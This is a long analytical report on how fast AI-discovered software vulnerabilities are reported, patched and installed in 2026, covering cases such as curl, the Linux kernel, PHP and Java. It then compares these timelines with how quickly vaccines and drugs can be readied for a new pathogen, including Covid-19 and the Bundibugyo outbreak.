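The share of reports that prove valid can differ greatly between projects, so an average over many projects is a poor guide to what a particular maintainer will receive. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 for which VulnCheck gives results, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had not decided on nine. Professional testers examined 97 findings rated high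 or critical from 48 projects. Help Net Security reported that 85 of these met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. The results may differ because the testers looked only at the highest-rated findings, and because curl's developers may be stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. People have also examined curl closely for years, so it may have few serious flaws left to find.

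Finally, Garrity says attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and he takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect few attacks if private reporting worked, so this number doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerated.

### How much can maintainers take on?

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so that they had time to design patches. They seem willing to engage. Tuskira found that half of those who acknowledged a report did so within about five hours, so most of the delay comes later. Maintainers also receive reports from other senders. By June, security reports to curl from all sources had doubled within a year, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. The article argues that efforts to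 secure open-source software will probably fail if they look for flaws without considering whether a project can respond.

Anthropic's own checking was another bottleneck. By October it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws. A flaw is still open to attack while it waits for review. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, so attackers can presumably find the same flaws independently too.

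In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends Claude's findings to projects that sign up, without human review. This removes a queue at Anthropic, but maintainers now have to check the findings themselves. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with their serious reports and have time for more. That is sensible, but it means the service will help least where the backlog is longest. Money might help more there. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, although The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes the sum as credits. Credits can pay for more AI scans and draft patches, but they can't pay volunteer maintainers for their time.

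Maintainers will soon have less time as well. Anthropic's current period before publishing details of a flaw is 90 days. For flaws reported from January 2027, it will aim to publish after 30 days if the flaw is of high or critical severity and 45 days otherwise, or earlier if there is a patch. A shorter period makes some sense if attackers with similar models can find the same flaws, because secrecy then protects users for less time. But if maintainers repair flaws no faster than they did in 2026, many deadlines will pass without a patch, and attackers will be able to learn about open flaws from the published details. The policy allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress, and Anthropic promises to try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

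### Organisations that repair their own code

Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Google's Chrome browser received fixes for 1,072 bugs in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026).

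Anthropic's customers have also repaired flaws in their own programs with Claude Security, a scanning tool. For each suspected flaw, it explains the problem, rates its severity, shows how to reproduce it and gives instructions for a patch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. In the first three weeks, the tool helped customers patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. That is about 30 times the rate of known repairs in the open-source projects since May. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic doesn't say how many companies took part or how serious the flaws were.

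Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who does the work. When a company scans its own code, the people who find a flaw can hand it directly to those who repair it. They don't need an outside firm to write a report, and they already know which parts of the program an attacker could reach. If the scan finds 200 flaws, a manager can take engineers off other projects for a month. A volunteer who maintains a small library has to check a stranger's claim, perhaps after a day at another job. Mozilla can avoid this delay even though Firefox is open source, because it has paid staff and runs its own scans.

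These examples probably make companies look faster than they are, because firms are more likely to publicise repairs than backlogs. For instance, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them rated high or critical, but Anthropic doesn't say how many Cloudflare had fixed. Companies also build open-source libraries into their products, so a firm that repairs its own code within a week may still wait months for a volunteer to repair a library it depends on.

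### Can AI write the patches?

Automating repairs as well could help maintainers who are short of time. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. The seven teams in the final built systems that searched for flaws and patched them without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew which flaws the systems should find. They tested whether each patch removed the flaw and left the program working.

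DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11 of those. Any one system would have found fewer flaws, since these totals combine the work of all seven. Using the AI models of 2025, the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152 on average.

The contest left out much of a maintainer's work. Its organisers could judge a patch by running tests, but a maintainer also has to consider whether the patch suits the program's design, whether it will cause trouble for users with unusual set-ups, and whether anyone will understand it in five years. Suppose a maintainer used to spend three hours writing a patch and two hours reviewing and testing it. If AI does the writing, each repair takes the maintainer two hours instead of five. But if the same AI leads ten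 times as many people to send in patches, the maintainer will be further behind than before.

### Repairs in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most servers and on Android phones. In May 2026 its creator, Linus Torvalds, complained about the many duplicate bug reports that people were producing with AI tools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Linux 7.4 rc2, Torvalds* (2026). By August he regarded unusually large updates as normal, and many of the fixes came from AI review. The tools then mostly found the bugs and people wrote the repairs, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026).

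The volume kept growing. Developers submit most of their new work at the start of each kernel release, and for version 7.4 they submitted 19,671 changes in that period, compared with the usual 13,000 to 14,000, according to Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History*. Torvalds took this as a good sign, because he would rather receive AI-driven work at the start of a release than as late fixes. He added that some of the increase may have come from developers expecting this version to receive long-term support, Linux Magazine's *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI* reported.

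On 8 November, Torvalds passed on more encouraging news from Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, a part of the kernel that lets administrators run small programs inside it, for example to filter network traffic. BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Linuxiac pointed out that if this continues, the developers can begin to work through their backlog. But Torvalds thought that most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point, and his announcement gave no numbers, according to Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2*. The evidence is therefore one maintainer's impression of one part of the kernel.

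Linux Stans suggests a plausible reason why BPF might have been first. Chris Mason, a developer at Meta, had for some time used AI to review changes to BPF and the networking code before they entered the kernel. Bugs caught at this stage never have to go through reporting and repair. Many of Starovoitov's fixes also come with an automatic test that warns developers if a later change brings the bug back. AI review before release matters for the long-run contest that Garfinkel and Dafoe described because it slows the arrival of new flaws, whereas scanning old code only removes existing ones.

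Things are much worse in memory management, another part of the kernel. Lorenzo Stoakes, one of its lead reviewers, has given up several of his areas because of the workload, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. He said that poor AI-generated work had grown from an occasional nuisance to about half of what he saw, "if not more". Much of it was proposed patches, so faster patch-writing had added to his work. Most open-source projects have fewer reviewers than the kernel, and a small project that loses its only experienced reviewer may be unable to release any repairs, however many patches it receives.

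## How long does it take for repairs to protect the systems in use?

A patch doesn't protect a computer until someone installs it, even if maintainers release it promptly. In 2017 the WannaCry attack encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* recounts that Microsoft had released a patch for the underlying Windows flaw two months earlier, and that computers with the patch were immune.

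Releasing a patch can raise the risk for a while, because attackers can study it. Suppose an update to a photo viewer adds one line of code that checks whether an image is too wide for the memory set aside for it. An attacker who compares the two versions can guess that the old one mishandles very wide images, then make such an image and send it to people who haven't updated.

Language models have made it much quicker to turn a patch into a working attack. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now assumes that attackers can do this instantly. It calls the assumption "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Until November 2026, the team gave users an extra 30 days to install a patch before it published the details of a flaw.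 It dropped the delay, arguing that the wait gave users a false sense of secrecy. The assumption of instant attacks is deliberately pessimistic, since some attackers will still find a published explanation easier to use than a changed line of code.

### How quickly attackers exploit flaws and users install patches

Estimates of how long attackers take vary widely. The table includes medians from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) and from the security company Rapid7 (2026). The other figures come from the security firms Flashpoint and Recorded Future and from Google, as reported in TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* (2026), Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) and VPNCentral's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* (2026).

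| Measured by | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Publication of a flaw to evidence of exploitation (median) | 120 days in 2025, 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Publication to entry on CISA's list of exploited flaws (median) | Down from 8.5 days to 5 |
| Flashpoint | Public disclosure to observed exploitation (average) | 44 days in 2025 |
| Recorded Future | Time attackers take to exploit a flaw (average) | 72 hours in 2025, 24 hours in 2026 |
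| Google | Time to exploitation, relative to the patch (mean) | 7 days before the patch |

All of these cover only flaws that attackers exploited, which are a small minority. They also draw on different lists. In March, CISA's had about 1,500 entries and VulnCheck's had 4,600, so VulnCheck includes many flaws that CISA leaves out.

Prompt patching can stop attacks even when the mean time from patch to exploitation is negative. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and two others 4 and 5 days after theirs, the mean is minus seven days, but prompt patching would still stop two of the three attacks.

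VulnCheck's falling median does not show that attackers are exploiting more new flaws, because a median can also fall when they take up fewer old ones. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4%. The Next Web reported that about 200 flaws were under attack within 31 days of publication, almost the same as VulnCheck's counts of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

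Organisations seem to be getting slower at installing repairs. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches compared records from more than 13,000 organisations with CISA's list. The median time to resolve a flaw was 43 days, and organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* (2026). A year earlier the median was 32 days, Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) reports. Since most of the flaws weren't fully repaired, the 43-day median presumably leaves out the slowest cases.

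Half of the exploited flaws come under attack sooner than VulnCheck's median of 80 days, and CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has exploited it. The difference between 43 and 80 days therefore doesn't mean that defenders have five weeks to spare.

The most dramatic figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website endorsed by many well-known security experts. In early 2026 it showed the average time to exploitation falling from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days, and it projected one minute by 2028. Jericho (2026) objected in *Zero Day Clock* that the site defined this time inconsistently, ending it either when attackers used a flaw or when a working exploit became available. He added that almost nobody systematically recorded exploitation in 2018, and that the public catalogue of flaws often has the wrong disclosure date. The site counted 320 flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure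 in 2024, while his database had 89.

Exploitation will also look faster in recent years even if attackers haven't sped up, because newer flaws have had less time to be exploited. Someone could have first exploited a flaw published in 2018 at any point in the past eight years, but one published in January 2026 has been public for only months. StackHawk (2026), which finds the Clock's trend convincing, cautions that 2026 is a partial year.

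Jericho works on Flashpoint's commercial database, which competes with the free sources the Clock uses. But Flashpoint's own average also fell, from 745 days to 44, so the Clock is probably right about the downward trend even if its countdown to one minute is wrong. By September, the Zero Day Clock's main page showed separate counts of published and exploited flaws, and its chart of exploited technologies started in 2021 because earlier records weren't comparable.

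### Why installation takes weeks

In Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them all* (2026), Ryan Dewhurst, who runs the security firm KEVIntel, calls CISA's three-day deadline for US agencies ambitious. Many people have to approve a change, and an organisation may take a long time just to work out which machines it has and who is responsible for them.

Patches need approval because they can break programs that relied on the old behaviour, so careful firms try them on a few machines first. Installing a patch may also mean restarting equipment, which a hospital can't do during an operation.

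Even a quick response can fail if an organisation has no accurate inventory of its software. In March 2017 the US credit agency Equifax began patching a serious flaw as soon as it was warned, and finished within days. But its staff relied on memory to find the affected software, and they missed one old web application. Attackers broke in through that application in May, went unnoticed for more than two months, and took records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory.

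Some equipment no longer gets patches. The manufacturer of the XWEB EVO, a controller that runs refrigeration in supermarkets, stopped releasing them in March 2026. When VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the device, someone tried to exploit it within 1 hour and 40 minutes, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). In a separate campaign, which France attributes to Iran, saboteurs compromised equipment at some 700 supermarkets, and French investigators found that it included controllers from the same product line.

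A shortage of staff delays repairs further. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Claude Mythos, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). A firm whose only technician also has other duties can't do that.

### Trailing-edge organisations and the long run

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* uses the term "trailing-edge organisations" for firms that rely on old software, spend little on security and install patches late. Such firms are common. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

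For many firms, slow repairs have been a reasonable gamble because skilled attackers are scarce. The paper argues that AI removes this protection in several ways. An attacker can leave most of the work to a model, which makes small firms worth attacking and lets people without technical skills join in. Investigators identify attackers partly by their habits and reused tools, and may learn less about who is responsible when a model carries out the attack. Models also turn published flaws into working attacks sooner, so even a firm that caught up with today's best practice might be too slow.

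The case for optimism starts from Garfinkel and Dafoe's point that when a program has a fixed number of flaws, enough searching eventually favours the defender. Some evidence from 2026 supports this. Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws that the company repaired in one Chrome update in July. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a threat intelligence unit, expect the surge of discoveries to level off once AI has worked through the existing code, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, the critic of Project Glasswing, thinks frontier models have so far been more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before its producers do.

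Both sides of this argument could be right, because they concern different defenders. Google may find nearly every flaw in Chrome and deliver the repairs automatically, but that doesn't help a firm that never installs its updates. In the first week of September 2026, decoy machines still recorded attempts to exploit a flaw published in 2017, according to the Zero Day Clock. The long-run advantage depends as much on installing repairs as on finding flaws, and the paper gives good reasons to expect trailing firms to invest only after an attack has hurt them.

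### The PHP flaws of October

In early August 2026, researchers at the security start-up Calif found two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and a large share of websites. An attacker could use them to take over a web server without logging in. People had known about some of the underlying problems since 2024 but thought them too complicated to exploit. Calif built working attacks with the help of AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

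PHP's developers spent two months preparing a patch in private with OpenAI, the security firm Wiz and others, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). A working exploit appeared online before the patch was ready, so the developers had to hurry. They warned users on 20 October and released the patch the next day.

Cloudflare switched on firewall rules to block the attack about nine hours before the public announcement. It recorded thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the following day. The organisations in the private group had known for weeks, while most website owners had a day's notice at most.

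It is less clear how many attacks succeeded. Amazon's security team said attackers were exploiting the flaw broadly, but the PHP Foundation knew of no successful attack, and a Calif researcher thought it wasn't yet being exploited widely. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution.

Users who had installed the patch needed to update again less than a month later, when PHP released repairs for 18 catalogued flaws, some as dangerous as the October pair, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* (2026). Many forgotten websites and devices with PHP built in will probably never receive either update.

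### Has a flood of discoveries become a flood of attacks?

VulnCheck's count of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck researcher Josh Bressers said the company knew of real attacks on 1,363 flaws, or about 1.4% (The Business Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026).

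Newly exploited flaws are a small, steady share of a fast-growing total, so their number is growing fast too. Many commentators nonetheless find the steady share reassuring. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) reports 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, also 1.4% of those published. That leaves 868 for the four and a half months up to 13 November. The rate rose from 2.7 newly exploited flaws a day to 6.4, while publications rose from roughly 195 a day to 477.

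Some of this increase may come from record-keeping. Clubic describes the 1,363 as additions to VulnCheck's catalogue in 2026, which can include old flaws and attacks that became known late. CISA's list shows slower growth. It showed no increase in exploited flaws in July, but by October additions were up 37% on the year before, while published flaws were up 105%. Both sources suggest that exploitation picked up in the second half of the year.

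In June, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast about 66,000 published flaws for the whole year and no change in the number needing urgent repair, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Both forecasts are now out of date.

Still, few of the flaws discovered have led to known attacks. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had exploited one of them, though they may exploit others later. Flaws that researchers found with AI don't seem to attract more attacks than others. By the middle of the year, VulnCheck had evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws.

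Counting flaws is also an imperfect way to count attacks. The two PHP flaws add only two to the total, but attackers tried to exploit them millions of times.

### The outages of mid-November

Microsoft 365 went down for about a day on 12 November. On 13 November the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. Transactions at JPMorgan Chase were delayed on 16 November, and the National Security Agency reportedly had trouble with a classified network on 18 November.

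US officials linked the disruption to patching. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption in the way the system works". He also said that the incidents were unrelated and that no attack had caused them. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate's intelligence committee, thought organisations had probably caused the problems by hurrying to repair flaws. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suspected that hurried repairs had also caused the NSA's outage.

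The organisations themselves gave other causes. Microsoft blamed a bug introduced in July, which left more than 80% of its gateway servers unresponsive. The FAA's trouble followed a router replacement, and JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, according to PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment*. The NSA cited "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance".

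None of these explanations mentions a security patch, but they don't rule one out, because routine maintenance often includes patching and a repair can introduce a bug. Hurried patching could therefore plausibly have contributed, though nobody has publicly shown that it caused any of the four outages.

It is still reasonable to worry that patches will cause outages. Suppose a company installs 1,200 patches in a month, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage. If these chances are independent, the company has about a 70% chance of at least one outage that month. Testing the patches first would lower the risk but delay the repairs. With so few flaws under attack, it makes sense to rush only the patches for exploited or exposed flaws and test the rest properly. Many firms are moving that way, according to *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*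 (Alspach, 2026). One consultant in the article warns that attackers can use AI to combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so firms can't ignore the other flaws forever.

### The Java flaw

On 17 November, Calif disclosed a flaw in Java, which about 90% of the 500 largest US companies use. One of its researchers had found the flaw in an hour with an OpenAI coding agent and built an attack in two more hours, spending less than $200 on AI, according to Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026). Calif went public early because news of the flaw had leaked again, and Oracle released its patch the same day.

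The attack works only with certain versions of Java on certain recent Intel and AMD processors, and attackers have to adapt it to each target program. Calif did not publish its attacks on specific products. By 18 November, Japan's computer emergency team knew of no real attacks, according to Mynavi News' *Oracle Javaに11件の脆弱性、「Java4Shell」は認証不要でコード実行の恐れ* (2026).

Installing this patch takes more work than usual because many business programs contain their own copy of Java. An administrator who updates the main copy on a server may leave three others unpatched. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that the usual tools for finding vulnerable components check the libraries a program uses, so they miss a flaw in Java itself. Calif's chief executive expects unpatched systems to remain at risk for another five to ten years.

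### Protections that do not wait for a patch

Administrators who couldn't update Java at once could start it with a setting that switches off the faulty code, though this made it somewhat slower. Firewall rules like Cloudflare's block known forms of an attack before they reach the program. They take hours to deploy. Cloudflare gave its PHP rules to all customers, including those who pay nothing. But someone has to know about the flaw first, and a new variant of the attack may get through.

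Network separation also works against flaws that nobody has found. If a supermarket's refrigeration controller isn't reachable from the internet, a stranger can't exploit it directly, whatever flaws it has. Unplugging a system takes minutes, but its users lose the service, as happened with the 32 British services. Permanent separation is more work, because the firm has to find every connection, decide which ones it needs and give its engineers another safe way in. For a large company with a poor inventory of its systems, that can easily take months.

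Memory-safe languages such as Rust automatically prevent most memory errors, in which a program writes to or relies on memory that it shouldn't. The PHP and Java flaws were both memory errors. Java is memory-safe, but its flaw was in hand-tuned machine code underneath, where the language's checks don't apply. Rewriting old programs is expensive, so developers often use memory-safe languages only for new code, and the benefit takes years to build up. Google did this with Android, and memory errors fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

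In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. This can rule out flaws that no test would catch, but it is slow. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI may reduce that work considerably. But a proof doesn't rule out mistakes in the specification or hardware, and firms that lag behind would benefit only when they replaced their old software with verified products.

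Once a patch exists, automatic updates can reduce the time to install it from weeks to hours or days, because nobody has to decide to install it. They cause users little inconvenience beyond an occasional restart. The supplier takes on more responsibility, because a faulty update can disable every customer at once. An attacker who gets into the supplier's systems can also reach its customers. On 16 November a researcher found that someone had added malicious code to scripts from Optimizely, a website-testing company, and 178 organisations were serving it to their visitors. Suppliers can limit both dangers by sending an update to a small share of customers first, though everyone else then waits longer for the repair.

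## How fast can vaccines and drugs be ready for a new pathogen?

A supplier can send a software repair to millions of computers overnight, but testing whether a vaccine is safe and works in people takes months. The fastest new vaccine to satisfy a strict regulator took 326 days, from 11 January 2020, when the genome of the Covid-19 virus became public, to 2 December, when Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Health agencies use the term "medical countermeasures" for vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests against a particular disease agent.

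### Where the 326 days went

The count leaves out the time before anyone knew there was a new virus. *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) gives an estimate of about a month between the first infection and the first report to the World Health Organization (WHO). The paper is from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that pays for vaccines against epidemic diseases.

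Most of the other figures in the table come from CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022). The design time comes from *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, the sequencing and manufacturing figures from King's *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* (2024), and the delivery figure from an interview with CEPI's head, Richard Hatchett, in McKinsey's *Accelerating pandemic response efforts*.

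| Stage | Covid-19 |
|---|---|
| Recognising the outbreak | About a month from first infection to first report |
| Sequencing | About 4 days from isolating the virus to publishing its genome |
| Design | 2 days (Moderna) |
| Animal tests | Partly alongside the first human trials |
| First batch for human trials | 42 days after the genome (Moderna) |
| Early human trials | 95 days (Pfizer), 133 days (Moderna) |
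| Large trial of effectiveness | About 4 months |
| Authorisation | Less than a month |
| Manufacture | About 11 billion doses by the end of 2021 |
| Delivery | About 3% of Africa's population fully vaccinated by September 2021 |

Early human trials (Phases I and II) test whether a vaccine is safe, which dose to use and whether the immune system responds. In the large trial (Phase III), researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a dummy injection and wait to see who falls ill.

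Pfizer injected its first volunteer 103 days after the virus's genome was published, began Phase III 95 days later and received authorisation 128 days after that. More than two-thirds of the total time therefore came after the company had a vaccine to inject. Moderna gave its first injection 63 days after finalising its vaccine's design, but its early trials took longer. Both vaccines contain mRNA, genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus.

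Developers normally go through these stages one after another, and few of the stages take much less than a year. In 2020, developers overlapped the stages. Regulators let human trials start before animal tests had finished, because they already had safety data on the same technology. Companies built up production before they knew whether their vaccines worked, often with public money covering the risk. According to CEPI, developers also cut the idle time between steps, such as waiting for a committee to meet, from about 12 months to less than three weeks.

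A country can authorise a vaccine sooner if it accepts weaker evidence. China authorised one from Sinopharm on 22 July 2020, day 193, because it seemed safe and produced an immune response, though nobody yet knew how well it prevented disease.

After authorisation, manufacturing limited how fast Covid-19 vaccines became available. King counts 32 vaccines approved somewhere by the end of 2021, but only five came early enough, and in large enough quantities, to make much difference to deaths worldwide. Contamination at one American plant spoiled 75 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine and stopped production for months. Export restrictions also kept many finished doses from countries waiting for them.

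### What a delay costs

If nothing slows their spread, infections that double every seven days grow from ten to about 200,000 in 100 days (a factor of 2^(100/7)). Infections that double every five days grow from ten to about 10 million (a factor of 2^20). Finishing a vaccine 20 days sooner would cut the number of infections by the time it was ready to about a seventh at the slower rate and a sixteenth at the faster one.

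This growth matters far more than any improvement in the attackers' AI over the same period. Even if that AI doubled in ability every three months, the hypothetical rate used earlier for cyber ability, it would be only about twice as capable after 100 days.

Real epidemics slow down well before they reach such numbers, because people avoid each other, governments impose restrictions and the virus runs out of people to infect. If a Covid-19 vaccine had been ready 100 days after the genome, the world would have recorded just over 2 million cases by then, according to CEPI's *What will it take?*. By December there were almost 70 million, 35 times as many, even though cases had doubled only about every six weeks on average, much more slowly than in the calculation above. A vaccine authorised in April 2020 would not have prevented all of the later cases, since factories would have needed months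 to make enough doses.

### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 CEPI proposed a goal of having a vaccine ready for first use, and for manufacture at scale, within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The G7 and G20 governments endorsed the goal, which now also covers drugs and tests.

Better organisation alone would not achieve it. CEPI estimated that a developer who combined the best practices of 2020 would still need 250 to 300 days. Based on the dates above, Moderna's start followed by Pfizer's trials would have taken 288 days, which is within that range.

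CEPI's plan to have a vaccine ready in 100 days does not wait for Phase III results. Developers would spend about five weeks adapting an existing prototype vaccine and eight weeks testing it in a growing number of volunteers, and regulators would take one week to approve it for the people at highest risk. They would base the approval on safety and immune response. Evidence that the vaccine prevents disease would come later, from the people who received it.

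To make a vaccine for a new pathogen quickly, developers need prototype vaccines for each dangerous virus family before the outbreak. Trial sites must be ready to enrol volunteers, factories must be able to switch products within days, and surveillance has to catch the outbreak early. Scientists also need an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts protection. Without one, a regulator who approves a vaccine based on the immune response it produces is partly guessing that it will protect people.

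The shortcut also makes it easier to miss rare serious reactions. If 3,000 people take a vaccine and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. Among 100 million people, that would mean 100,000 serious reactions. This risk might be acceptable for nurses facing a virus that kills half the people it infects, but much less so for healthy children during a mild epidemic, so CEPI would start with the people at highest risk.

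In January 2026 the target was still out of reach in many areas, according to the *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks progress towards the target. Research funding had fallen again, and the United States had closed its programme for next-generation Covid-19 vaccines and its centres for discovering antiviral drugs. Most candidate products had not got past Phase I, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026). Drugs were in the worst position, with funding falling and fewer candidates in development.

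But the response can be very quick when a candidate vaccine already exists. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* reports that in 2024 Rwanda began vaccinating health workers against Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, within 10 days of declaring an outbreak. The Sabin Vaccine Institute supplied more than 2,700 doses of an experimental vaccine it had already developed.

### The Bundibugyo outbreak

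The mission's first large test was an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026. The virus is a rare relative of the Zaire ebolavirus, which caused the West African epidemic of 2014–16. Bundibugyo had killed 30% to 50% of patients in two earlier outbreaks, but no vaccine against it was at an advanced stage of development. CEPI's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* attributes this to the lack of a paying market rather than a scientific gap.

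On 5 May 2026, WHO learned that an unknown illness was killing people, including health workers, in Ituri, an eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A laboratory in Kinshasa analysed samples on 14 May and confirmed Bundibugyo virus, which causes Ebola disease, the next day, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, 12 days after the first report. The declaration took 138 days in the West African Ebola epidemic, according to Lurie and Kelland's *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (2026).

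Recognition could have been even faster. The usual field test, GeneXpert, detects Zaire ebolavirus but not Bundibugyo, which substantially delayed confirmation of cases, according to IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026).

Vaccine developers also started quickly. The Serum Institute of India took two weeks to make the first doses of a vaccine designed at Oxford University, and volunteers in Britain received it 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time this took in the West African epidemic. IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026) records that an mRNA vaccine from Moderna reached its first volunteers on 4 August.

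Progress then slowed, and the Oxford vaccine did not enter an efficacy trial until 30 November, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026). That was 209 days after the first report and 129 days after the first volunteer. Moderna had taken about as long to get from its first volunteer to an efficacy trial for Covid-19. The Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine within two weeks, according to pharmaphorum's *First trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine starts in UK*, so a shortage of doses did not cause the delay.

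According to CEPI, the delays arose partly because there was little earlier data on Bundibugyo from the fastest vaccine technologies, and because laboratories still can't measure the immune response quickly. Researchers also had to wait for cross-border agreements before they could move blood samples from survivors. In an interview in Kelland's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, CEPI's deputy head, Aurélia Nguyen, also pointed to the more than 100 armed groups in the region, which make trials dangerous and trust hard to win.

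Even an existing vaccine took months to reach a trial. Ervebo protects against Zaire ebolavirus, and WHO's advisers did not prioritise it in May. They reversed that decision on 31 July, after new data suggested that it might also work against Bundibugyo, and the trial began in October. Congo also received 50,000 doses for health workers, although WHO (2026) said in August that it was "not known whether it provides protection" against Bundibugyo in humans.

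The trial vaccinates the contacts of each confirmed patient, known as a "ring". This targets the people most likely to be infected, but it depends on finding them, and new cases keep appearing among people nobody was monitoring, according to AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026). allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* reports that WHO expects results in early 2027. So even if everything goes well, proof that a vaccine works will come at least 240 days after the first report.

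Drug trials have gone faster because they test existing products. The main one began in July and compares an antibody treatment, the antiviral remdesivir, and a combination of the two. It enrolled its 200th patient 14 weeks after the outbreak was declared, making it the fastest randomised trial of Ebola treatments so far. It has since needed more than 1,000 patients, because only 21% of those in the trial have died, compared with about half in the wider outbreak, according to Reuters' *Ebola Bundibugyo treatment and prevention trials could deliver results in three weeks* (2026). When fewer patients die, researchers need a larger trial to distinguish a drug's effect from chance. The low death rate doesn't prove that the drugs work, since everyone in the trial gets close medical care and people who reach a trial centre may be less ill when they arrive. Results may come before Christmas.

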